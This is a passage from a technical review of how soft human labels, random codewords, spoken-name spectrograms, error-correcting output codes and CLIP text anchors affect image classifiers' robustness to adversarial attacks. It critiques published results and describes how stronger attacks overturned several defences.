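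The first experiment tested networks on shifted data. Peterson and colleagues trained eight architectures from scratch on 9,000 of the pictures at a time, with either human or one-hot labels. On the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10's usual training set, which these networks had not seen, human labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On ImageNet pictures of loosely related things, such as zebras in place of horses, they raised it from 49.4% to 51.4%. The loss improved much more, falling from 0.7 to 0.5 on the first set and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the second, partly because the networks trained on human labels were far less confident when wrong.

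A second experiment compared several kinds of label. Peterson and colleagues took networks already trained on the usual 50,000 pictures and fine-tuned them, meaning that they trained them further, on 9,000 CIFAR-10H pictures. Besides one-hot and human labels, they tried mixup and two variants of the human labels. One variant averages the human labels over each class, which gives ten fixed class-similarity targets. The other draws a new one-hot label for each picture in every epoch, with probabilities equal to the vote shares. Averaged over the eight architectures, the cross-entropy was:

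| Labels in fine-tuning | Against human labels, held-out pictures | Against true labels, new test set |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Mixup | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Human, averaged by class | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Human, per picture | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| One-hot, drawn from the votes | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Labels for individual pictures predict people's answers clearly better than class averages do. But on the new test set with ordinary labels, the difference is only about 0.01, so class averages provide most of the benefit there. Peterson and colleagues concluded that the gains come from imitating human uncertainty and not just from softness, but they did not include evenly smoothed labels, which would have been the most direct test of that conclusion.

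### Attacks on networks trained with CIFAR-10H

Peterson and colleagues expected human labels to help against attacks because similar classes make good targets for an attacker. The gap formula gives a reason to doubt this, because votes for a similar class narrow the optimal gap between it and the correct class.

They attacked only the networks fine-tuned on human labels and on one-hot labels, so the results cannot separate similarity from softness. They tried limits from 4 to 8 and, finding no significant differences, reported results for 4, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Under FGSM, the results were as follows, with the largest gain in accuracy first:

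| Architecture | Accuracy, one-hot (%) | Accuracy, human (%) | Change (points) | Loss, one-hot | Loss, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet preact | 17 | 29 | +12 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Wide ResNet | 24 | 35 | +11 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| ResNet | 15 | 23 | +8 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| DenseNet | 17 | 19 | +2 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| VGG | 7 | 8 | +1 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Shake-Shake | 39 | 39 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| ResNext | 25 | 24 | −1 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
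| PyramidNet | 22 | 19 | −3 | 5.7 | 2.8 |

The loss after the attack was about half as high with human labels as with one-hot labels. Accuracy was higher with human labels in five of the eight architectures, lower in two and the same in one. Under PGD, the loss of the human-label networks rose more slowly and soon levelled off, from which Peterson and colleagues concluded that these networks take much more effort to attack successfully. But PGD still reduced accuracy to 1% for every network trained on human labels, compared with 0% for every network trained on one-hot labels.

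A network can have a lower loss after an attack and still be just as easy to fool. Suppose an attacked picture of a cat has logits of 0 for cat, 6 for dog and 0 for truck. The network classifies it as a dog, with a loss of 6.0. Halving all the logits reduces the loss to 3.1, but the network still classifies the picture as a dog. As with defensive distillation, rescaling the logits does not make the network harder to fool. Human labels may lower the loss in a similar way, by making the network less confident in its mistakes. To check this, one could divide the one-hot network's logits by a constant until its confidence matches that of the human-label network, then compare the losses again.

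Rescaling can't explain the accuracy gains of up to 12 points under FGSM. A more likely explanation is that FGSM's single step misses adversarial examples, since PGD finds them for almost every picture within the same perturbation limit.

### Asking each person for more than one class

Voting loses information about individual doubt. If every participant is 51% sure that a picture shows an automobile and 49% sure that it shows a truck, they all vote "automobile" and the label is one-hot. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, report that CIFAR-10H's participants agreed with the original label 95% of the time on average. The votes therefore move only about 0.05 of the probability off the original class, far less than the 0.3 that uniform label smoothing needed for notable accuracy under PGD.

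Collins and colleagues asked each person for probabilities instead. Their dataset, CIFAR-10S, covers 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, mostly those with the most disagreement in CIFAR-10H, and has about six labels per picture from a pool of 248 people. Each participant does three things:

1. Name the most likely class and give its probability.
2. Optionally do the same for a second class.
3. Tick every class that the picture definitely does not show.

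Collins and colleagues then spread the remaining probability evenly over the other classes that the participant did not rule out. For example, if someone gives 70% to truck and 20% to automobile, and rules out five of the other eight classes, the last three get 3.3% each. The final label is the average over participants. The method needs fewer people but more of their time in total. Each response takes about 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a vote, so six responses take about 192 seconds and 51 votes take about 92.

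To test robustness, they trained three architectures on 7,000 pictures and varied the labels on only 900 of them. They then measured the loss after FGSM with a limit of 4. On held-out CIFAR-10H pictures, with 95% confidence intervals, the results were:

| Labels on the 900 pictures | Loss after FGSM |
|---|---|
| One-hot | 15.5 ± 7.5 |
| Random | 13.5 ± 1.4 |
| Uniform | 10.2 ± 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10H | 8.8 ± 1.8 |
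| CIFAR-10S | 8.9 ± 1.6 |

Uniform labels, which favour no class, give almost four fifths of the improvement that CIFAR-10H labels give over one-hot labels. The interval for uniform labels includes both human results, so the experiment does not show that human information helped against the attack. Collins and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack, only the loss, which has the weakness described above. They tried PGD but found the measure unstable and left it for further investigation.

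In *Soft labels and supervised image classification*, a thesis from the University of British Columbia, Tyrväinen collected human ratings of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and turned them into soft labels. Participants saw one picture at a time and rated how much of each class's characteristics it had, instead of choosing its class. Even a sharp picture of an automobile can get some probability for truck this way, so the labels come closer to measuring class similarity than votes do.

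Tyrväinen trained a residual network on these labels and compared it with networks trained on the original labels and on evenly smoothed labels. The network trained on human ratings resisted targeted attacks better than both. This comparison is the most relevant of the three studies because it includes even smoothing, but it isolates the effect of similarity only if the smoothed labels were as soft as the human ones. Class-similarity labels should also help most against targeted attacks, because most wrong classes do not resemble the picture and training on these labels widens the gaps between those classes and the correct one.

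Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020, too late for Peterson and colleagues to use but two years before CIFAR-10S. Neither study used AutoAttack or an adaptive attack, and Tyrväinen mentions neither in the thesis's abstract. A stronger attack would add little for Peterson's networks, since plain PGD already reduced their accuracy to 1%, but it could change the conclusion for the other two sets of labels. A simple adaptive attack would run PGD on the logits and first target the wrong class that people rated most likely.

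### More reliable benefits on unaltered pictures

Training on soft labels from human judgements makes a network's uncertainty more like people's. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared these labels with majority votes on 1,103 CIFAR-10H pictures, chosen to cover all levels of disagreement. They trained a small classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained network, using ten random seeds. Accuracy was nearly equal, at 78.1% with soft labels and 78.5% with majority votes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's answers and the network's, which is 0 when the two distributions match, was 0.60 with majority votes and 0.41 with soft labels, a reduction of 32%. The paper reports 32% as the average reduction over three datasets, but its figures for the other two, both language tasks, give reductions of only 13% and 16%.

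Soft labels also delayed overfitting, since validation loss started to rise later in training. Singh and colleagues call this improved robustness, but they did not test the models against adversarial attacks.

Human soft labels also beat uniform label smoothing on both loss and accuracy. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 8,000 CIFAR-10H images. Training on human soft labels gave a loss against human labels of 0.51 and an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 0.63 and 85.9% for uniform smoothing and 0.73 and 85.7% for majority-vote labels. Mixup had the highest accuracy, 88.2%, but its confidence matched its accuracy least well.

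Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found a similar advantage on a language task with 100 annotators per item. The correlation between the network's uncertainty and people's was 0.64 with human labels. It was between 0.45 and 0.49 across five strengths of even smoothing, about the same as with majority votes. Even smoothing softens every label equally, so it gives the network no information about which items are ambiguous.

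Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also shuffled the human labels between pictures, which reduced accuracy to 12%. This shows that the labels must match their pictures, but not whether class similarity matters, because the shuffle also moves the correct class. The control suggested earlier, which shuffles only the wrong classes' probabilities within each label, would test that.

Some of the accuracy gained from human labels may come from correcting mistakes in the original ones, since the votes of fifty annotators can overturn a wrong label. Peterson's one-hot networks used the original labels, so comparing them with the soft-label networks mixes the effect of correcting labels with that of softening them. Pavlovic and colleagues separated these effects by also training small networks on one-hot labels from the new majority vote. On ordinary handwritten digits, correcting the labels changed accuracy by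 between −0.9 and +1.7 points, and softening them added another 0.9 to 4.9. On blended digits that all annotators agreed on, correction added 9 to 15 points and softening another 4 to 7. A robustness test of human labels would need the same majority-vote control, because a network trained on fewer wrong labels could also classify more adversarial images correctly.

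## Vectors, codewords and sounds in place of class probabilities

The soft labels described so far have one entry per class, and nearly all are probability distributions. A label embedding can be any list of numbers that stands for a class, such as a random vector, a string of bits or the sound of the class's name. The network outputs a vector of the same length, and the predicted class is the one whose label vector is nearest to that output.

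Word vectors used in this way would encode class similarity, but most of the embeddings that researchers have tested as a defence are random or evenly spaced. These don't encode class similarity, so any protection they give a network must come from something else.

Let $g$ be the network's output for a picture and $\mu_k$ the label vector of class $k$. The network prefers class $y$ to class $j$ when $g$ is closer to $\mu_y$ than to $\mu_j$. Expanding the squared distances gives

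$$\|g-\mu_j\|^2 - \|g-\mu_y\|^2 = 2\,g^{\top}(\mu_y-\mu_j) + \|\mu_j\|^2 - \|\mu_y\|^2$$

The squared length of $g$ cancels, so the comparison is linear in the output. The nearest-vector rule is therefore equivalent to an ordinary last layer with logits $z_k = 2\mu_k^{\top}g - \|\mu_k\|^2$, except that the designer fixes its weights before training. The left side is the logit gap, so the linear estimate applies to it. Placing the label vectors further apart does not help by itself, because the network can scale up its output to match, which only rescales the logits.

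### Random codewords

*Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (Saito and Roy, 2018) gives each class a codeword of 128 random numbers between −1 and 1. The squared difference between two such numbers averages 2/3, so two codewords are typically about √(128 × 2/3), or 9.2, apart, and most pairs are within about 5% of that. The codeword for truck is therefore no closer to the one for automobile than to the one for frog, except by chance. The network's 128 outputs pass through tanh, which keeps them between −1 and 1, and training minimises the squared error between these outputs and the correct class's codeword.

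They also trained a network on one-hot labels with squared error, which helps to separate the effect of the loss from that of the codewords. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) under untargeted white-box attacks was:

| Attack | One-hot, cross-entropy | One-hot, squared error | Codewords, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| FGSM, limit 0.1 | 19.3 | 66.6 | 60.4 |
| Basic Iterative Method, limit 0.1 | 4.2 | 24.0 | 39.0 |
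| PGD, limit 0.1 | 4.1 | 60.8 | 83.9 |
| DeepFool | 3.1 | 6.1 | 58.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.2 | 3.9 | 58.5 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.1 is about 25/255, or about three times the usual limit. An accuracy of 83.9% at that limit would beat the best network on RobustBench.

Results from the Basic Iterative Method show that the figure is wrong. The attack is almost the same as PGD and was run with the same limit. Saito and Roy ran PGD with 40 steps of 0.01 from a random starting point, and the Basic Iterative Method with 10 steps of 0.05 from the original picture. PGD could also have reached every adversarial example that the Basic Iterative Method found, so it missed one on at least 45% of the pictures. The gap was wider on a set of clothing pictures, where accuracy was 80.2% under PGD and 8.9% under the Basic Iterative Method.

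Gradient masking is the likely cause when two attacks with the same limit give such different results. Single-step FGSM also does more damage than 40-step PGD, which is the first of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. Strongly smoothed networks showed the same pattern, with large steps succeeding where small ones got stuck.

The attack's loss is probably part of the problem. An untargeted attack on squared error pushes the output away from the correct codeword, but that need not bring it closer to any other. Suppose the codewords are (0.5, 0) for cat and (−0.5, 0) for dog, and the output for a cat image starts at (0.5, 0). Moving it to (0.5, 0.9) raises the squared error from 0 to 0.81, yet the network still classifies the image as a cat. Moving it to (−0.1, 0) raises the error only to 0.36 but changes the classification to dog. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values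 always mean a stronger attack, and squared error does not meet that definition here. With 128 dimensions and ten codewords, most directions lead away from the correct codeword without leading to another.

The standard Carlini–Wagner attack fails because it treats each output as the score of one class, which makes no sense with 128 outputs and ten classes. Saito and Roy therefore rewrote it to compare distances and move the output towards a chosen codeword until that codeword is the nearest. This raised the success rate of targeted attacks from 36.8% to 85.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.6% to 71.5% on MNIST.

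They point out that the codeword network still did better than the ordinary one, on which both versions of the attack always succeeded. But the attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change a picture, so a properly working version should succeed on nearly every picture. Defences against such an attack should be compared by how large the changes have to be, and they report only the success rates.

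Switching from cross-entropy to squared error while keeping one-hot labels raised accuracy under PGD from 4.1% to 60.8%, about 70% of the total gain, so much of the apparent robustness did not need codewords. But the Carlini–Wagner attack, which suits a network with one output per class, reduced this network's accuracy to 3.9%. Saito and Roy calculated upper bounds on how much each convolutional layer can amplify a change in its input. The bounds were up to three times smaller with squared error than with cross-entropy, which they took as support for the robustness results. However, they did not measure the logit gaps, which matter just as much in the linear estimate.

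### Spoken class names

In *Beyond Categorical Label Representations for Image Classification*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) used sounds as labels. They made one recording of each class name with a text-to-speech program and converted it to a spectrogram, a 64 × 64 matrix of the strength of each frequency over time. The network outputs a matrix of the same size, and the predicted class is the one whose spectrogram is nearest to it. Training minimises the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors and linearly with large ones.

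They attacked three architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with FGSM and a five-step version of it, both targeted and untargeted. The speech-trained networks were consistently much more accurate under attack than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 their clean accuracy was similar, for instance 92.1% compared with 92.8% for one architecture.

A spectrogram does contain a kind of similarity, though it is similarity of sound. "Dog" and "frog" rhyme, but the animals look quite different. To find out what mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiments with labels of the same size that contain no speech:

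- shuffled spectrograms, cut into 64 slices along the time axis and put back in another order;
- pictures of ten randomly placed blobs, different for each class;
- matrices of random numbers;
- constant matrices, in which every entry has the same value and only that value differs between classes.

The first three did about as well under attack as speech, while constant matrices did worse. Shuffling raised the average distance between labels from 23.8 to 35.3. Reordering every spectrogram in the same way would have left the distances unchanged, so the shuffling must have differed from class to class. It therefore disrupted the resemblance between rhyming names as well as the words themselves. Random matrices have no meaning and no systematic similarity to one another, so neither property can explain the gain.

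Chen and colleagues' explanation is that labels with many dimensions and high entropy give a stronger training signal. They calculated an entropy of 12.00 for the blobs, 11.35 for both shuffled and unshuffled spectrograms, 0.47 for one-hot labels on CIFAR-10 and 0 for constant matrices. This order matches the ranking in the robustness tests.

However, this entropy seems to measure only how varied the numbers inside a single label are. A 64 × 64 matrix has 4,096 entries, and if all of them differ, the entropy of their values is log₂ 4,096, or 12. Word vectors with 50 entries scored 5.64, which is log₂ 50. Adding a different tiny amount, about a millionth, to each entry of a ten-class one-hot label would raise its entropy from 0.47 to 3.32, although the training target would hardly change. It is hard to see how raising this entropy could make a model robust.

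Their low-dimensional random labels also count against the explanation. These short random vectors have fewer entries to vary, so their entropy cannot be as high, yet networks trained on them were about as robust as those trained on the large matrices. The networks did learn less well from small training sets. The paper's introduction says that low-dimensional labels lack the benefits of the larger ones, but this is true only of learning from little data.

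Constant matrices may do badly because each label amounts to a single number, which puts all the classes along one line. The output has to pass the classes in between to get from one end to the other, and with 100 classes, neighbours are very close together. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 19% to 34% with the nearest-label rule, compared with 68% to 71% for ordinary networks. The constant matrices differ from the other labels in both spacing and entropy, and the experiment does not show which of the two matters.

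The comparison with ordinary networks changes the loss as well as the labels. Chen and colleagues argue that the Huber loss does not explain the improvement, because their low-dimensional labels also used it and did worse than the large matrices. But those labels did worse only when training data was scarce, so the argument does not cover robustness. The natural control would be a network trained on one-hot labels with the Huber loss. Saito and Roy tested a similar network, using squared error instead, and it looked robust to PGD but failed against the Carlini–Wagner attack.

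The attack is also short, at five steps. Its untargeted version only pushes the output away from the correct spectrogram, as in the codeword experiments. The targeted version aims at the spectrogram of only one random class per picture. Chen and colleagues did not use restarts, AutoAttack or transfer attacks, and no retest with stronger attacks seems to have been published.

### Fixed class centres and the attacker's loss

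A stronger attack on a similar design removed almost all of its robustness. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, fix one centre per class before training and place the centres as far apart as possible. For ten classes this puts every pair at the same distance, so the centres contain no class similarity. The loss is half the squared distance between the network's output and the centre of the correct class:

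$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|g(x)-\mu_y\|^2$$

Pang and colleagues argue that cross-entropy keeps falling as logit gaps widen, so training spreads the outputs thinly over the space. The squared distance instead pulls the outputs for each class into a dense cluster. Earlier work had suggested that robust training needs many more examples than ordinary training, and they hoped that dense clusters would provide enough examples locally.

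They reported robustness even under strong adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues argued that these attacks were not adaptive because they still maximised cross-entropy. The defence calculates cross-entropy using the negative distances to the centres as logits. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. With gaps that large, the gradient vanishes, as it does in defensive distillation.

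Dividing the logits by a constant, the remedy that had worked on distilled networks, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped cross-entropy and minimised the quantity that decides the answer, the squared distance to a wrong class's centre:

$$\|g(x')-\mu_j\|^2$$

They ran this attack for each wrong class $j$ in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a limit of 0.031, or 8/255.

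They conclude that whenever a defence changes the training loss, the attacker's loss also needs careful study. Their first guess is always that the standard cross-entropy attack no longer suits the network. The attack on class centres should also work on Saito and Roy's codewords and Chen's spectrograms, because both designs choose the nearest label vector.

### Error-correcting output codes

Error-correcting codes were invented for sending messages over noisy channels. The sender adds redundant bits so that the receiver can recover the message even if some bits arrive wrong. Dietterich and Bakiri applied the idea to classification in the 1990s, and it later became a defence in which the attacker's changes take the place of the noise. This is a small code for four classes:

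| Class | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 | Bit 6 | Bit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Automobile | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Truck | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Any two rows differ in exactly four bits, so their Hamming distance is four. If the smallest Hamming distance in a code is $d$, the nearest codeword is still correct after up to $\lfloor (d-1)/2 \rfloor$ wrong bits, which is one bit here. For example, if an attacker flips bit 3 of the output for a cat, the result differs from the "cat" codeword in one bit and from every other codeword in at least three. One-hot labels differ in only two places, so they cannot correct any errors.

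Each column is a separate two-way classification task. Bit 5 separates animals from vehicles, while bit 2 separates cats and trucks from dogs and automobiles. The codewords are all equally far apart, so the code itself contains no information about which classes are similar. A designer could give similar classes similar codewords, which might make the tasks easier to learn, but an attacker would then have fewer bits to flip to change a prediction from cat to dog. *The Role of Codeword-to-Class Assignments in Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) studies which class should get which codeword.

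In 2019, Verma and Swami, in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, tested codes of 16, 32 and 64 bits with entries of −1 and 1. They took the codewords from Hadamard matrices, in which any two rows differ in exactly half their entries. A 16-bit code therefore has a distance of 8 and corrects three wrong bits. The probability of class $k$ depends on how well the outputs agree with its codeword $C_k$:

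$$p_k = \frac{\max(\tanh(z)\cdot C_k,\,0)}{\sum_i \max(\tanh(z)\cdot C_i,\,0)}$$

This rule gives intermediate probabilities over a much larger region than softmax, which does so only when the logits of two classes are almost equal. Verma and Swami therefore expected an attacker to need larger and more coordinated changes to get a confident wrong answer.

Error correction works only if the bits do not all fail together. In a single network they share the same features, so one change to the picture can flip many of them. Verma and Swami therefore divided the bits among several networks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) was:

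| Design | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot with softmax, one network | 86.4 | 7.0 | 8 |
| 16-bit code, one network | 86.6 | 9.9 | 8 |
| One-hot, several networks | 87.7 | 10.0 | 24 |
| 16-bit code, several networks | 88.8 | 51.5 | 76 |
| 32-bit code, several networks | 89.1 | 57.4 | 78 |
| Mądry's adversarially trained network | 87.1 | 47.0 | 8 |

Replacing the one-hot labels with a code made little difference in a single network, and using separate networks with one-hot labels didn't help much under PGD. Only codes and separate networks together seemed to beat adversarial training.

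### How attackers overcame the codes

Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because the defence kept nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of that size can turn every picture into the same grey square, so no classifier should do better than chance. Verma and Swami had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same results, because accuracy fell to near zero when larger changes were allowed.

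The cause was the software, which squashed each output into a fixed range, took a logarithm and applied softmax. The attack's cross-entropy then took another logarithm. This chain is numerically unstable and prevented the attack from getting useful gradients. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squashing and the first logarithm and used the Carlini–Wagner loss, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 20% at a limit of 0.031. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, ran every attack from five random starting points and accepted an adversarial example from any step. This reduced accuracy to below 5%, compared with the original 57%.

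Attackers can also choose which wrong answer the network gives. *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (Zhang, Tondi and colleagues, 2020) presents a targeted attack that works on the bits directly. It concentrates on the output that agrees least with the target's codeword and continues until every output agrees. Against a network with one output branch per bit, it reached the chosen class for 98.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 100% for the Carlini–Wagner attack on a one-hot network. Its changes were about 20% larger in Euclidean size, so the code added only a little protection.

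The same attack undermines the claim that these networks are unsure about adversarial examples. When the attacker aimed for a more confident mistake, the average probability of the wrong class reached 0.993, compared with 0.908 for the correct class before the attack. The attack then needed a slightly larger change to the input, and its success rate fell to 82.7%.

An attacker does not need the network's weights. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) labelled pictures with the defended network's answers, trained a substitute network on them, and attacked the defended network with adversarial examples made against the substitute. On CIFAR-10, output codes did worse than no defence except when the attacker had only 1% of the training data. On pictures of clothing, the codes did about 7 percentage points better than no defence.

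### Independent networks and adversarial training

Philippon and Gagné (2023) argue in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* that the earlier networks still shared too much. In Verma and Swami's design, groups of bits share most of their layers. Philippon and Gagné trained a separate network for every bit and attacked the result with versions of PGD based on Tramèr's, without the unstable operations.

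On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 0.031, the lowest accuracy under these attacks was 1.4% when four bits shared their early layers, 7.1% when two did and 26.4% when none did. An ensemble of 16 ordinary networks fell to almost 0%, so having many networks was not enough without the code. Longer codes did not help, although they correct more errors. Philippon and Gagné think this is because the columns of their 32-bit and 64-bit codes were more alike, which made the networks more likely to fail together. Researchers are still studying how to choose the code, and *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) proposes learning the codewords.

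They then added adversarial training in two ways. One generates attacked pictures for each network separately, and the other generates them for the ensemble as a whole, as *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) had done. That earlier work reported about 18 percentage points more accuracy under attack than adversarial training alone. Philippon and Gagné's results with a 16-bit code and independent networks were:

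| Attacked pictures in training | PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.8 | 26.4 |
| Made for each network | 2 | 80.7 | 41.6 |
| Made for each network | 5 | 75.2 | 44.2 |
| Made for the ensemble | 2 | 80.5 | 34.2 |
| Made for the ensemble | 5 | 78.2 | 36.4 |
| Made for the ensemble | 10 | 77.5 | 34.8 |

Making the pictures separately works better, probably because an attack on the ensemble can succeed by flipping as few as four of the 16 bits, and the other networks then train on pictures that do not fool them.

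These figures may still be too high. Without adversarial training, accuracy was 41.1% when PGD returned its final picture and 26.4% when it returned the last successful one, so the attack often found an adversarial example and then moved away from it. An attack with better-chosen steps might find more of them. Philippon and Gagné checked that accuracy falls to about 0% at a limit of 0.08, which is evidence against severe masking. But they did not use AutoAttack or the combination of nine separate targets and five restarts that had reduced accuracy under Tramèr's attack on the original codes from below 20% to below 5%.

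They also left out an ordinary network of the same design with adversarial training, so the table can't show whether the code adds anything to adversarial training. That comparison matters because Tramèr and colleagues found that many of the defences they examined were less robust when combined with adversarial training than adversarial training was alone. Mądry's original network, which is larger, scored higher than every row of the table on both measures, though under a shorter PGD attack.

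## Class hierarchies and text embeddings in adversarial training

Label vectors that encode meaning do not protect a network by themselves. Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2020), in *A Deep Dive into Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, attacked a zero-shot network, which recognises classes that had no pictures in the training set by matching pictures to lists of attributes. On a set of animal pictures with 85 attributes per class, a single FGSM step with a limit of 0.01 reduced the network's accuracy on new animals from 62.0% to 14.8%. Adversarial training does make networks more robust, so it allows a better test of whether class similarity adds anything.

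Similarity could bring two benefits there, fewer errors or milder ones, and robust accuracy measures only the first.

### How LAAT turns class names into targets

LAAT, short for language-driven, anchor-based adversarial training, comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor-Based Adversarially Robust Zero-Shot Learning Driven by Language*. It takes its label vectors from CLIP, a pair of networks that encode pictures and text. CLIP's training on 400 million captioned pictures gives a picture and its matching text similar vectors. LAAT uses only the text encoder and trains a separate image network in four steps:

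1. Put each class name into a sentence such as "This is a photo of a cat" and encode it. The resulting vector, scaled to length 1, is the class's anchor.
2. Spread the anchors apart with an expansion algorithm.
3. Attack each training picture with seven PGD steps at a limit of 8/255.
4. Train the image network so that its output for the attacked picture is closer to the correct anchor than to any other.

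If $f$ is the network's output, also of length 1, and $a_k$ the anchor of class $k$, the loss is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{f(x+\delta)^{\top}a_y}}{\sum_k e^{f(x+\delta)^{\top}a_k}} \;-\; f(x)^{\top}f(x+\delta)$$

The first term is cross-entropy with a one-hot label, where the logits are the cosines between the output and the anchors. The second term keeps the output for the adversarial image close to the output for the clean one.

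Although the label is one-hot, the gap between two classes' logits cannot exceed the distance between their anchors, $\sqrt{2-2\cos}$. If the anchors have a cosine of 0.8, the logits can differ by at most 0.63, compared with 1.41 for anchors at right angles. LAAT therefore allows only small logit gaps between similar classes, much as a class-similarity target does.

To recognise a new class, such as zebra, LAAT encodes its name in the same way and adds the embedding to the list of anchors. This can work because CLIP's text encoder puts zebra close to horse, which the network may have trained on.

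### Why the anchors need spreading

CLIP's anchors for the CIFAR-100 classes are close together, with an average cosine between two anchors of 0.70 to 0.78, depending on the version of CLIP. Li and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 to maximise the cosine between its output and the correct anchor. After 200 epochs, its accuracy was still far below that of a network trained on evenly spaced class centres, the design Pang and colleagues proposed. Li and colleagues attribute this to close anchors lying near the decision boundary, which leaves more room for adversarial examples.

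Crowding also makes it easy to score well with an output that doesn't depend on the image. If the average cosine between anchors is 0.76, a fixed output pointing to the middle of the cluster has an average cosine of about 0.87 with the correct anchor, so telling the classes apart can improve the score only a little.

The expansion algorithm treats the anchors like cities crowded around the north pole and spreads them over the hemisphere. It first rotates them so that their average direction points to the pole. If $\theta_i$ is an anchor's angle from the pole and $\theta_0$ the largest such angle, the new angle is

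$$\tilde\theta_i = \frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_0}$$

If the furthest anchor is 45° from the pole, for example, every anchor's angle from the pole doubles. Each anchor keeps its longitude, so neighbouring anchors stay next to each other. The expansion stops at 90° because anchors from opposite sides could otherwise meet in the other hemisphere. The expansion lowers the average cosine to between 0.20 and 0.25.

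The need to spread the anchors is weak evidence against using class similarity. Random sentences from Wikipedia also had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.67, so most of the crowding comes from how CLIP encodes text in general. A component that all anchors share adds the same amount to every logit, so it doesn't change the softmax output.

The comparison with evenly spaced centres is stronger evidence against it. With the same cosine loss, these centres outperformed even the expanded text anchors on the 100 classes used in training, although the centres contain no similarity information. But they are also further apart on average, so the comparison changes both spacing and similarity. Assigning the expanded anchors to the wrong classes, so that the "cat" anchor stands for trucks, for example, would remove the similarity information and keep the spacing.

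### Seen and unseen classes

Li and colleagues measured what each part of LAAT contributes. The seen classes in this table are all 100 CIFAR-100 classes. The unseen ones are 20 classes left out of training, and the network chooses among five of them at a time, so guessing would give 20%. The accuracies (%) for seen and unseen classes come from different networks and are not directly comparable:

| Training | Seen, clean | Seen, PGD | Unseen, clean | Unseen, PGD |
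|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original anchors, cosine loss | 25.3 | 13.5 | 45.8 | 30.0 |
| Expanded anchors, cosine loss | 45.7 | 23.4 | 45.7 | 32.5 |
| Expanded anchors, cross-entropy | 50.5 | 25.6 | 59.4 | 38.9 |
| The same with the smoothness term | 49.4 | 27.1 | 56.1 | 40.8 |

Spreading the anchors helps most on seen classes, while switching to cross-entropy helps most on unseen ones. Cross-entropy only requires the correct anchor to be the nearest to the output, however far away it is. Accuracy rose after the switch even though the average cosine between the output and the correct anchor fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

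LAAT keeps most of its robustness on unseen classes under a stronger attack, with 37.0% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 40.8% under PGD. The best earlier method, which is also given one picture of each new class, reached 39.3% under PGD. On larger pictures from ImageNet, LAAT did worse than that method under PGD, with 30.2% compared with 35.2%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 25.2%.

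Zero-shot classification needs class similarity, since evenly spaced centres don't indicate where a new class belongs. But similarity may help there only by making the new classes recognisable, with adversarial training providing the resistance to attack. The seen classes are a better test of whether similarity itself adds robustness, and on these the text anchors showed no advantage over even spacing.

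### Fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder

Most later work starts from CLIP's image encoder, which already recognises many classes but is easy to fool. TeCoA, an earlier method by Mao and colleagues, fine-tunes the encoder on adversarial ImageNet images with one-hot labels over the class names. This makes the encoder more robust but damages the match between images and text that zero-shot classification depends on.

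Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AGFT*, replace the one-hot labels with the original CLIP's own predictions. If $f_0(x)$ is the original encoder's output for the clean picture, the target for class $k$ is

$$q_k = \frac{\exp\big(\gamma\cos(f_0(x),a_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\gamma\cos(f_0(x),a_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $\tau$ is CLIP's usual temperature, and a $\gamma$ below 1 softens the target. The resulting class-similarity target differs from image to image.

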